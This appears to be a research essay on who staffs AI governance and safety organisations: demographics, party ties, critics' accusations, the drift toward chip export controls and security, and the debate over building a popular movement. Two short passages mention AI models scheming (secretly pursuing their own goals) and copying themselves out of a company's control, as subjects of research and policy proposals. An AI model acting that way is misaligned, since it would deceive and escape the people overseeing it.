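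How researchers sort the answers can also create or remove an apparent trend. Rethink Priorities' original report on the 2020 round found that about 76% of respondents selected only "white" as their ethnicity. A later table gives 81.5% for the same year, presumably because it handles multiple or missing answers differently. The 2024 figure was 75%, which is almost unchanged from the original 2020 figure but clearly lower than the later one.

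Surveys also miss people who have left. In the EA Survey, people who joined the movement recently include a higher share of women and a lower share of white people than those who joined long ago. The movement may have become better at attracting a wider range of people, or it may always have attracted them but lost them sooner than others. In the second case, today's newcomers will also become less varied over time. Governance groups' staff pages have the same problem because they omit former staff.

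### Ethnicity, nationality and class

No survey has reported the ethnicity of AI governance staff. The nearest baseline is a February 2020 count of 459 people listed on the team pages of 21 organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future. About 14% were people of colour, who held 4% of leadership posts but about a quarter of support jobs.

The count relied mainly on photographs, and its author accepted that this would misclassify some people. It probably missed some people of mixed ethnicity who look white, which makes it hard to compare with the EA Survey, where respondents describe themselves. It also included a fellowship for AI researchers that aimed to improve diversity. The fellowship accounted for 6% of the core staff in the count and 26% of the people of colour.

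People of colour filled 20% of core posts at university-based organisations, compared with 3% at the others, most of which were independent charities. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, and much of the field has since grown outside universities. If the pattern held, that growth would have made the field whiter, whatever careers the new staff came from. But nobody seems to have repeated the count, and independent groups may have changed how they recruit.

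Some EA organisations have tried to diversify their staff through hiring. Several removed names from the early stages of applications but found that this did not help more people from underrepresented groups advance. One kept its searches open until it had qualified candidates from such groups, but dropped this practice because programmes were struggling without staff. Other methods made staff more diverse at some organisations, though not always among their leaders.

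Readers of the 2020 count disagreed about whether its findings mattered. Its author argued that homogeneous groups miss talented people, and that officials in poorer countries might not trust research on global priorities from an almost entirely white field. A donor replied that an organisation that wants different perspectives should look for them directly, by hiring people with other academic backgrounds and ideologies. This argument is strong when the aim is variety of opinion, but it does not address the concern about trust, because an institute could employ people with very different views and still look unrepresentative to the governments it advises.

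Surveys usually record where people live or work, not their nationality. An Indian lawyer who moves to Washington for a think tank job adds to the field's range of nationalities but is counted as an American resident. In Bo and colleagues' sample, 85 of the 93 researchers worked in North America or Europe. In the 2020 EA Survey, 69% of respondents lived in the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia or Canada. The share living elsewhere had risen to 31%, from 22% in 2018. Policy jobs may counter this trend, since an EA Survey report on location found a growing share of respondents in Washington.

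Class is the least documented characteristic. None of these surveys reports parents' occupations or family income, and the best available substitute is the university people attended. Of the 1,652 people who named a university in the 2024 EA Survey, almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25 and almost 80% one of the top 200. These figures measure educational background better than class, since students from rich and poor families may attend the same university. They also cover the wider EA movement, and there are no equivalent figures for former officials in AI governance.

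A small charity can collect such data. Animal Charity Evaluators' *2024 Staff Diversity Survey Results* covers race, gender, age, disability, first language and residency status, and the charity uses the results to review its hiring and parental leave. AI governance groups do not seem to publish anything similar. An office of ten has good reason to be cautious, because a table of ages and ethnicities could identify individuals. GovAI, with 60 staff, could probably publish totals without that risk.

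### Did senior hiring widen the age range?

Age is the only demographic measure on which professional hiring probably made the specialist groups more varied, though this is inferred from people's careers rather than from age surveys. Several of the former officials named earlier had spent 14 years or more in government or the armed forces, so they are probably at least in their late thirties. GovAI and IAPS still open their fellowships to undergraduates. The age range in these groups has therefore almost certainly widened since the early 2020s.

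An office's age range can widen a lot while the typical employee's age barely changes. An invented office might have 18 staff aged 24 to 32, with an average age of 28. If it hires two former officials aged 55, the range grows from eight years to 31, but the average rises only to 30.7 and the median barely moves. The office would have nobody aged 33 to 54. Something similar could happen in AI governance if employers have plenty of juniors to choose from and recruit a few very senior people for their policy posts.

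The median age in the EA Survey rose from 27 to 31 between 2020 and 2024. Most of this change looks like existing members aging, since the median would have risen by the same four years if the same people had answered each time. Recruitment also contributed, as recent members first became involved at about 28 on average, compared with about 25 for the earliest members. Both averages are well below the age of most mid-career officials. In the 2024 survey of alignment researchers, most respondents were under 30.

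Hiring for concern about AI catastrophe could also hold the average age down. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* finds that, in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, those with five years' experience or less saw greater risks in advanced AI than their senior colleagues did. Nobody has tested whether lawyers and officials follow the same pattern. If they do, employers who require this concern would rule out a larger share of older applicants than of younger ones, even without considering age.

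## Party ties, political outlook and research subjects

The party someone has worked for does not determine what they believe about AI, and those beliefs do not determine what they write about. A researcher who fears that humans will lose control of AI, for example, may publish mostly on chip exports. Critics of the field often treat evidence about a researcher's party ties, beliefs or subjects as if it established the other two.

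### Party experience at an advocacy group

Research groups seldom mention parties in their staff biographies, and government service is a poor guide to party ties. Jenny Marron, who now leads IAPS, worked at the State Department from 2010 to 2019, under presidents of both parties. Advocacy groups reveal more because they hire people partly for their political contacts. In late November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that campaigns on AI policy, listed 36 staff.

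Counting only biographies that name a politician, campaign or party body whose party is known, five of the 36 had been Democratic politicians or worked for Democrats. Brad Carson, ARI's president, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Doug Calidas and Blair Mallin worked for Senator Amy Klobuchar, Chris MacKenzie for three Democratic members of the House, and Stephanie Justice for the Democratic National Committee. Only Mitch Kominsky, former counsel to Senator John Barrasso, had worked for a Republican.

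Three more biographies are ambiguous. They mention Senate campaigns, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and unnamed "national political" teams, but no party affiliation. A broader rule would also count three employers with a clear political leaning, each of which appears in one biography: the progressive Groundwork Collaborative, the conservative Heritage Foundation and Utah's state auditor, an elected post that Republicans hold.

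| Coding rule | Democratic | Republican | None or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Broader, with employers of a clear leaning | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| Strict, if the three ambiguous cases were all Democratic | 8 | 1 | 27 |
| Strict, if the three ambiguous cases were all Republican | 5 | 4 | 27 |

Democrats outnumber Republicans under every rule, but the numbers are very small. If each of the six people in the first row had been equally likely to work for either party, a split of five to one or wider would occur about 22% of the time. The Democrats' rank is more informative than their number. The president, chief of staff and heads of government affairs and communications all have Democratic backgrounds, while Kominsky is a vice president for government affairs, one rank below Calidas.

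Defence experience is slightly more common than party experience at ARI. Seven biographies mention the armed forces, a military academy or the Pentagon. Nobody on the November page lists a job at GovAI, IAPS or MATS. An October copy of the page included McKenna Fitzgerald, a former MATS research manager and deputy director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who was no longer listed by late November. ARI therefore recruits very differently from the research groups, and its party balance is a poor guide to theirs.

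### The charge that Republicans are cover

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, accuses AI safety organisations of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while their staff, donors and policies stay overwhelmingly Democratic, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Bull Moose counted half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections that the movement had retained.

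Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a summary of the report behind the charge, describes a network of donors around Dustin Moskovitz and the AI company Anthropic. By its figures, the network has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It has also made more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of them to Democrats.

The figures have several problems. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which cover all its causes, not only AI. But Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, describes roughly the same total as support for Democrats and "left-wing causes". In the summary, the 99.8% covers the whole network's political giving, including that of Reid Hoffman and Sam Bankman-Fried, while Buzzetti applies it to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Moskovitz's $135 million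 is about 22% of the $611 million, so most of the political money came from people other than the field's largest funder.

Buzzetti also accuses the groups of having "blocked the hiring of Republicans". An organisation could refuse to employ Republicans and still pay Republican lobbyists, so both accusations could be true. But he names nobody who was turned away, and neither document counts staff by party, which is the evidence most needed to support the hiring accusation.

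Bull Moose has an interest in the outcome because it wants federal law to override state AI rules, many of which AI safety groups support. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blogger's criticism of the report, Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* lists $351 million in Republican-leaning political spending by Elon Musk during and since the 2024 elections. None of this makes Bull Moose wrong about the donors, but Musk's spending weakens the suggestion that one-sided giving is peculiar to AI safety.

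ARI and Coefficient Giving do not appear to have answered the charge publicly. The fullest reply comes from Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who leads Humans First. The group grew out of a CAIS project with early money from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it brought together Trump supporters and left-wing organisers at a church hall in New York. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organisation under Kremer, who told the Examiner that left and right "operate in completely different ways".

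Some Trump supporters suspected that Humans First was still an effective altruist project presented as a conservative one. Kremer replied that it had separated from CAIS before she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to CAIS for several years. The charge that she is cover is weak, because she runs the organisation and seems to have ended its alliance with the left. However, Humans First is a campaign group, so her case is little evidence of how a think tank treats a Republican researcher.

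The known Democrats on ARI's staff page outnumber the one known Republican and include ARI's president, which fits Bull Moose's description. It fits equally well with ordinary lobbying, in which a group hires people who know each party's offices. The AI industry also hires this way. According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, a co-leader of the industry's main political fund, Leading the Future, was once press secretary to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer.

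Party is also a weak guide to opinions on AI. Zach Graves heads the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right with an economist who advises ARI. When asked about its funders in The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, Graves described intense disagreement about AI within both parties. Hiring a Republican may therefore add less variety of opinion than critics or employers assume, and two Republicans may disagree more with each other than with a Democratic colleague.

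In September 2026 the Trump administration itself began to attack effective altruism (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Critics quoted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called the attacks a distraction from public concern about AI. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and traced much of the campaign to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. Johnston chose which accounts to analyse, and also found frequent posters with no known industry ties, including a few on the left. The study covers a later wave of criticism than the Bull Moose report, so it doesn't show who was behind that report.

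Whatever its source, the campaign gives employers a practical reason to prefer candidates with Republican contacts or no history in effective altruism. Hiring on that basis would change the backgrounds listed on staff pages without necessarily changing anyone's beliefs.

### Criticism from the left

Critics on the left object to some of the same people for different reasons. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, lists more than 100 senior Biden administration staff who went to work in the AI industry. The group argues that companies are hiring them to gain influence over a future Democratic administration. It searched for former officials at AI developers, chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies and investors, then checked their careers against biographies and government records.

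The tracker excludes think tanks, so it can't show how many former officials joined AI governance groups. It also covers only one administration and doesn't include the total number of senior officials who left, so a hundred people could be a large or small share of them. The Revolving Door Project accepts that cuts to the civil service pushed some officials out, but argues that they could have found work outside AI.

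Bull Moose sees the hiring of Democratic officials as evidence that AI safety is a partisan cause, while the Revolving Door Project sees it as evidence that companies are buying access. A think tank that hires a former Biden official could face both suspicions, whatever that person believes about catastrophic risk.

Critics also object to effective altruism's moral outlook and its allies, and hiring more staff with experience in Congress would not answer those objections. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that the movement gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to lead instead because the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

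### Who feels at home

Employers may select for political outlook without asking about parties. Geoffrey Miller complained of ageism in the comments on gergo's post about experienced applicants. He also wrote that showing "value-alignment" to these employers meant signalling left-leaning values, atheism and globalism. He saw no logical connection between those values and AI safety, and thought younger staff took them for granted.

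Patrick Gruban of Successif agreed that effective altruism leans left, but thought this less true of AI safety non-profits than of other non-profits. He had sometimes been uncomfortable as the only person in the room with different views, and took a while to realise that this did not mean he was unwelcome.

Neither man described a hiring decision. Gruban's experience suggests how an office could stay politically uniform even if its managers were fair, since a less patient candidate might have taken the discomfort as a rejection and left. A lopsided pool of applicants would have a similar effect. In the 2024 EA Survey, 4.5% of respondents placed themselves on the right. If an employer picked 20 people at random from such a group, the chance of getting nobody from the right would be 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. An office with no conservatives is therefore weak evidence of a political filter, as is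 the small number of conservatives in the 2024 survey of alignment researchers. Horizon denies screening fellows for ideology.

People inside AI safety have complained more broadly that the field is insular. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 experts what mistakes their community had made, and eight thought it had been too closed to other groups and disciplines. Two of the eight regretted its poor relations with researchers on present-day harms such as discrimination, and two wanted more contact with universities. Another two criticised jargon that puts newcomers off.

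Two also thought the community undervalued other disciplines. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, who now advises ARI, argued that technical researchers misunderstand human values because they do not consult social scientists. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, said the community looks as if it is seeking power partly because it prefers people worried about AI risk when hiring and awarding grants.

McLean invited criticism of the field by asking about mistakes, and did not treat the 17 interviewees as a representative sample. Those who did not mention insularity may still have thought it a problem. A reader commenting on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* suggested that the interviewees were culturally close to Open Philanthropy. If so, the complaint about insularity is more persuasive, since insiders had less reason to exaggerate it, but people further from the field's main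 funder might have named different mistakes.

Selecting people for their concern can also affect research findings. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals, with ape language research from 50 years ago. The paper warns that researchers already worried about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A former intelligence analyst hired partly for sharing that worry could make the same error, despite having different training.

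Shazeda Ahmed, an outside observer of this culture who studies the politics of AI, and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied four areas: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In each, they argue, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce one another. For example, a student might join a reading group, take careers advice from the same circle and later write papers for the forum where the group found its books.

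Ahmed and colleagues argue that members of the AI safety community spread into companies, universities and policy organisations and take its culture with them. A count by employer could therefore show great variety among people who learned to think about AI in the same places. The argument is limited as evidence about recent hiring because their account covers the community around the time of FTX's collapse, before most of the appointments of former officials. They also deliberately leave out parallel communities, so they do not show that AI safety is more uniform than, for example, defence policy or the study of AI ethics.

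People who learned about AI risk after 20 years in government may be only loosely part of this community. A sociology paper presented in August 2026, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies in technical AI safety. Medvetz found a similar mixture in think tanks, and former officials could likewise connect government with AI governance. Nobody has yet studied whether these former officials bring different ways of judging evidence or adopt those already used in the community.

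### China, chips and security

Professional hiring may also have changed what people study. In March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) advised the Trump administration on its plan for AI in *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). Marron, then director of policy and engagement, was the named contact. IAPS shared "the President's vision" of AI as an opportunity and warned that Chinese developers were only about six months behind American ones. It recommended building trust in American AI, denying adversaries access to advanced chips, and preparing for new capabilities.

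A reader could easily conclude that a former State Department official had turned a research group towards national security. The dates tell against it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| April 2024 | IAPS publishes a study of ways to verify where AI chips are |
| May 2024 | IAPS asks whether consumer graphics chips undermine export controls |
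| October 2024 | Marron joins IAPS |
| January 2025 | President Trump takes office |
| March 2025 | IAPS sends its recommendations to the White House |

IAPS was studying export controls before it hired Marron and before the change of government, so neither event can explain why it took up the subject. Government policy still might, because chip controls had been in force since 2022 and officials needed advice on enforcing them. Funders may also have influenced the choice. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving counts export controls among the field's successes, so researchers could reasonably expect support for such work. But funders may instead have supported a subject that researchers had already chosen, and only dated grants and research plans could show which came first.

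The new administration more plausibly explains the language. IAPS quoted Trump's stated policy of enhancing America's "global AI dominance" and presented its proposals as ways to achieve it. Anyone answering a government's request for advice has reason to use that government's terms, whether or not they once worked for it. The best test would be to compare this response with one IAPS wrote for the Biden administration, before Marron arrived.

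Much of what IAPS proposed would be familiar to the early field. It asked for research on AI agents, deception and models that copy themselves out of a company's control. It also wanted a federal centre to test advanced models, either a restructured version of the existing safety institute or a replacement for it. Concern about catastrophe remained, mostly in the technical recommendations, but the risks in the opening summary are economic disruption and attacks by adversaries, with no mention of AI escaping human control.

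LawAI narrowed its work from several global problems to AI while its founders were in charge, so the change did not depend on outside professionals. At the Frontier Security Institute, the security agenda and the former officers arrived together in 2026. CAIS wanted an institute for national security and recruited people suited to it, so the subject probably determined the hires as much as the hires determined the subject. None of the three groups is a clear case of experienced professionals arriving first and a new research agenda following.

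Supporters of the security agenda can argue that it is correct as well as convenient. IAPS cites an estimate that AI companies use 60–80% of their computing power to run models for users. If so, a country short of chips must choose between serving users and developing better models. IAPS expects the effect of chip export controls to grow over time and blames DeepSeek's success on weak early controls. Someone worried about catastrophe could support the controls to keep dangerous models from spreading, while a defence official could support them to stay ahead of China.

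Other critics object to the race narrative itself. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes both the "geopolitical race" and the "existential threat" as political narratives that affect which research governments fund and what policymakers can imagine. The blogger at Pixel Envy notes that the AI industry's campaigners, Bull Moose and their opponents all treat Chinese AI as a threat, and that people outside the United States and China may feel threatened by both. On this view, a field that replaced a shared fear of superintelligence with a shared fear of China would not be much more varied in outlook.

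Another objection comes from within AI safety. Gabriel Alfour, who devised a campaign to brief politicians directly on extinction risk, complains in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that think tanks care too much about respectability. He thinks most politicians have never heard the argument about extinction. If he is right, a paper that presents AI risk as a security problem may secure a meeting but leave out the main point. Hiring experienced officials could make this worse, since they know which claims sound eccentric in government. But they may also know how to present an unfamiliar claim so that officials listen.

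The security agenda also complicates Bull Moose's accusation. Bull Moose's summary describes a network of non-profits that opposes the administration's agenda of competition with China, but IAPS, which grew out of an organisation with roots in effective altruism, had asked the administration to tighten chip controls against China. Either IAPS is an exception or Bull Moose's description is too simple. IAPS's wording does not prove that it agrees with Republicans either, and Anton Leicht, a writer on AI politics, warned in a 2025 post listed in *Threading the Needle* that "transparent political opportunism" could hurt AI policy with both parties.

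### A popular base or expert credibility

Leicht is also the most prominent opponent of attempts to build a mass movement for AI safety. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that the cause has two political assets, the credibility of its experts and genuine, spontaneous public support for regulation. He fears that a movement funded by AI safety donors would damage both.

His first concern is that useful policies keep changing. Movements gather around simple, stable demands, but a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths. Nobody can see the risk of an AI catastrophe falling, so a movement would have no agreed measure to justify changing its demands. He expects more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology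 companies, to take over the movement.

His second concern is reputation. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed the opposition to it was spontaneous. Leicht argues that senators could have dismissed that opposition if donors had visibly organised it. Radical campaigners sometimes make moderates look reasonable, but only when the public can tell the two apart. In AI safety, the two often share funders. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people or artists.

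Supporters of a broader base think the expert strategy has already failed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, describes a protest against the AI race in San Francisco that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing side of Humans First, argued that Congress would regulate AI anyway and that organised groups of voters would decide how. He said AI safety could never match the industry's money without allies.

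McCoy and others want to start with concerns people already have, such as jobs, surveillance and children's safety, and connect them to catastrophic risk. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for video makers, objected that the people AI already affects most have little say in the field. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends meeting people in unions, churches and town halls. The advocacy group ControlAI has turned to popular video makers instead. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one paid YouTube collaboration reached 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000.

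Transformer's reporter treats the firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's house in April 2026 as a sign that angry people need a political outlet. The man arrested had posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group that condemned the attack. Under Leicht's argument, the attack would instead be a warning that a movement gives its opponents extremists to point to. CAIS dismissed John Sherman over his podcast remarks a little over two weeks after hiring him, which also illustrates the danger. Sherman later said he regretted his words.

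Events in 2026 supported parts of each position. Humans First's alliance of left and right lasted about a month, which fits Leicht's doubt that such different groups can share a programme. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found similar scepticism about uniting striking writers, opponents of data centres and superintelligence researchers. But in November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

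McCoy could cite those results as proof that organised voters matter. Leicht could reply that the winning issue was data centres, not human extinction, and that he had expected other causes to take over in this way. Gage separates "AI Safety" from "AI Populists", who care more about who controls the technology. The populists' political funds opposed ten candidates in the general election and all ten lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The AI safety network that Carson helps lead backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, which reflects the national swing to Democrats at least as much as the network's strategy.

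Both strategies need experienced professionals, so hiring them does not settle this dispute. An institute that relies on expert credibility will want someone like Leigh Nolan, who knows how officials make decisions. A movement needs people who have organised campaigns, and the populist group Tomorrow Together has a leader from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Both hires would count as professionalization, but one would strengthen the strategy Leicht prefers and the other the strategy he opposes.

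Experience doesn't show which route is better, either. A former diplomat may trust private meetings because most of her career depended on them, and a union organiser may trust mass pressure for the same reason. If AI governance groups recruit mainly from the national security agencies, they will have many staff who can judge whether a minister will accept a proposal, but few who can judge whether people at a town hall meeting will. Such staff might add to the field's expert credibility, but they would not make it more representative of the people whose support McCoy and Singh want.
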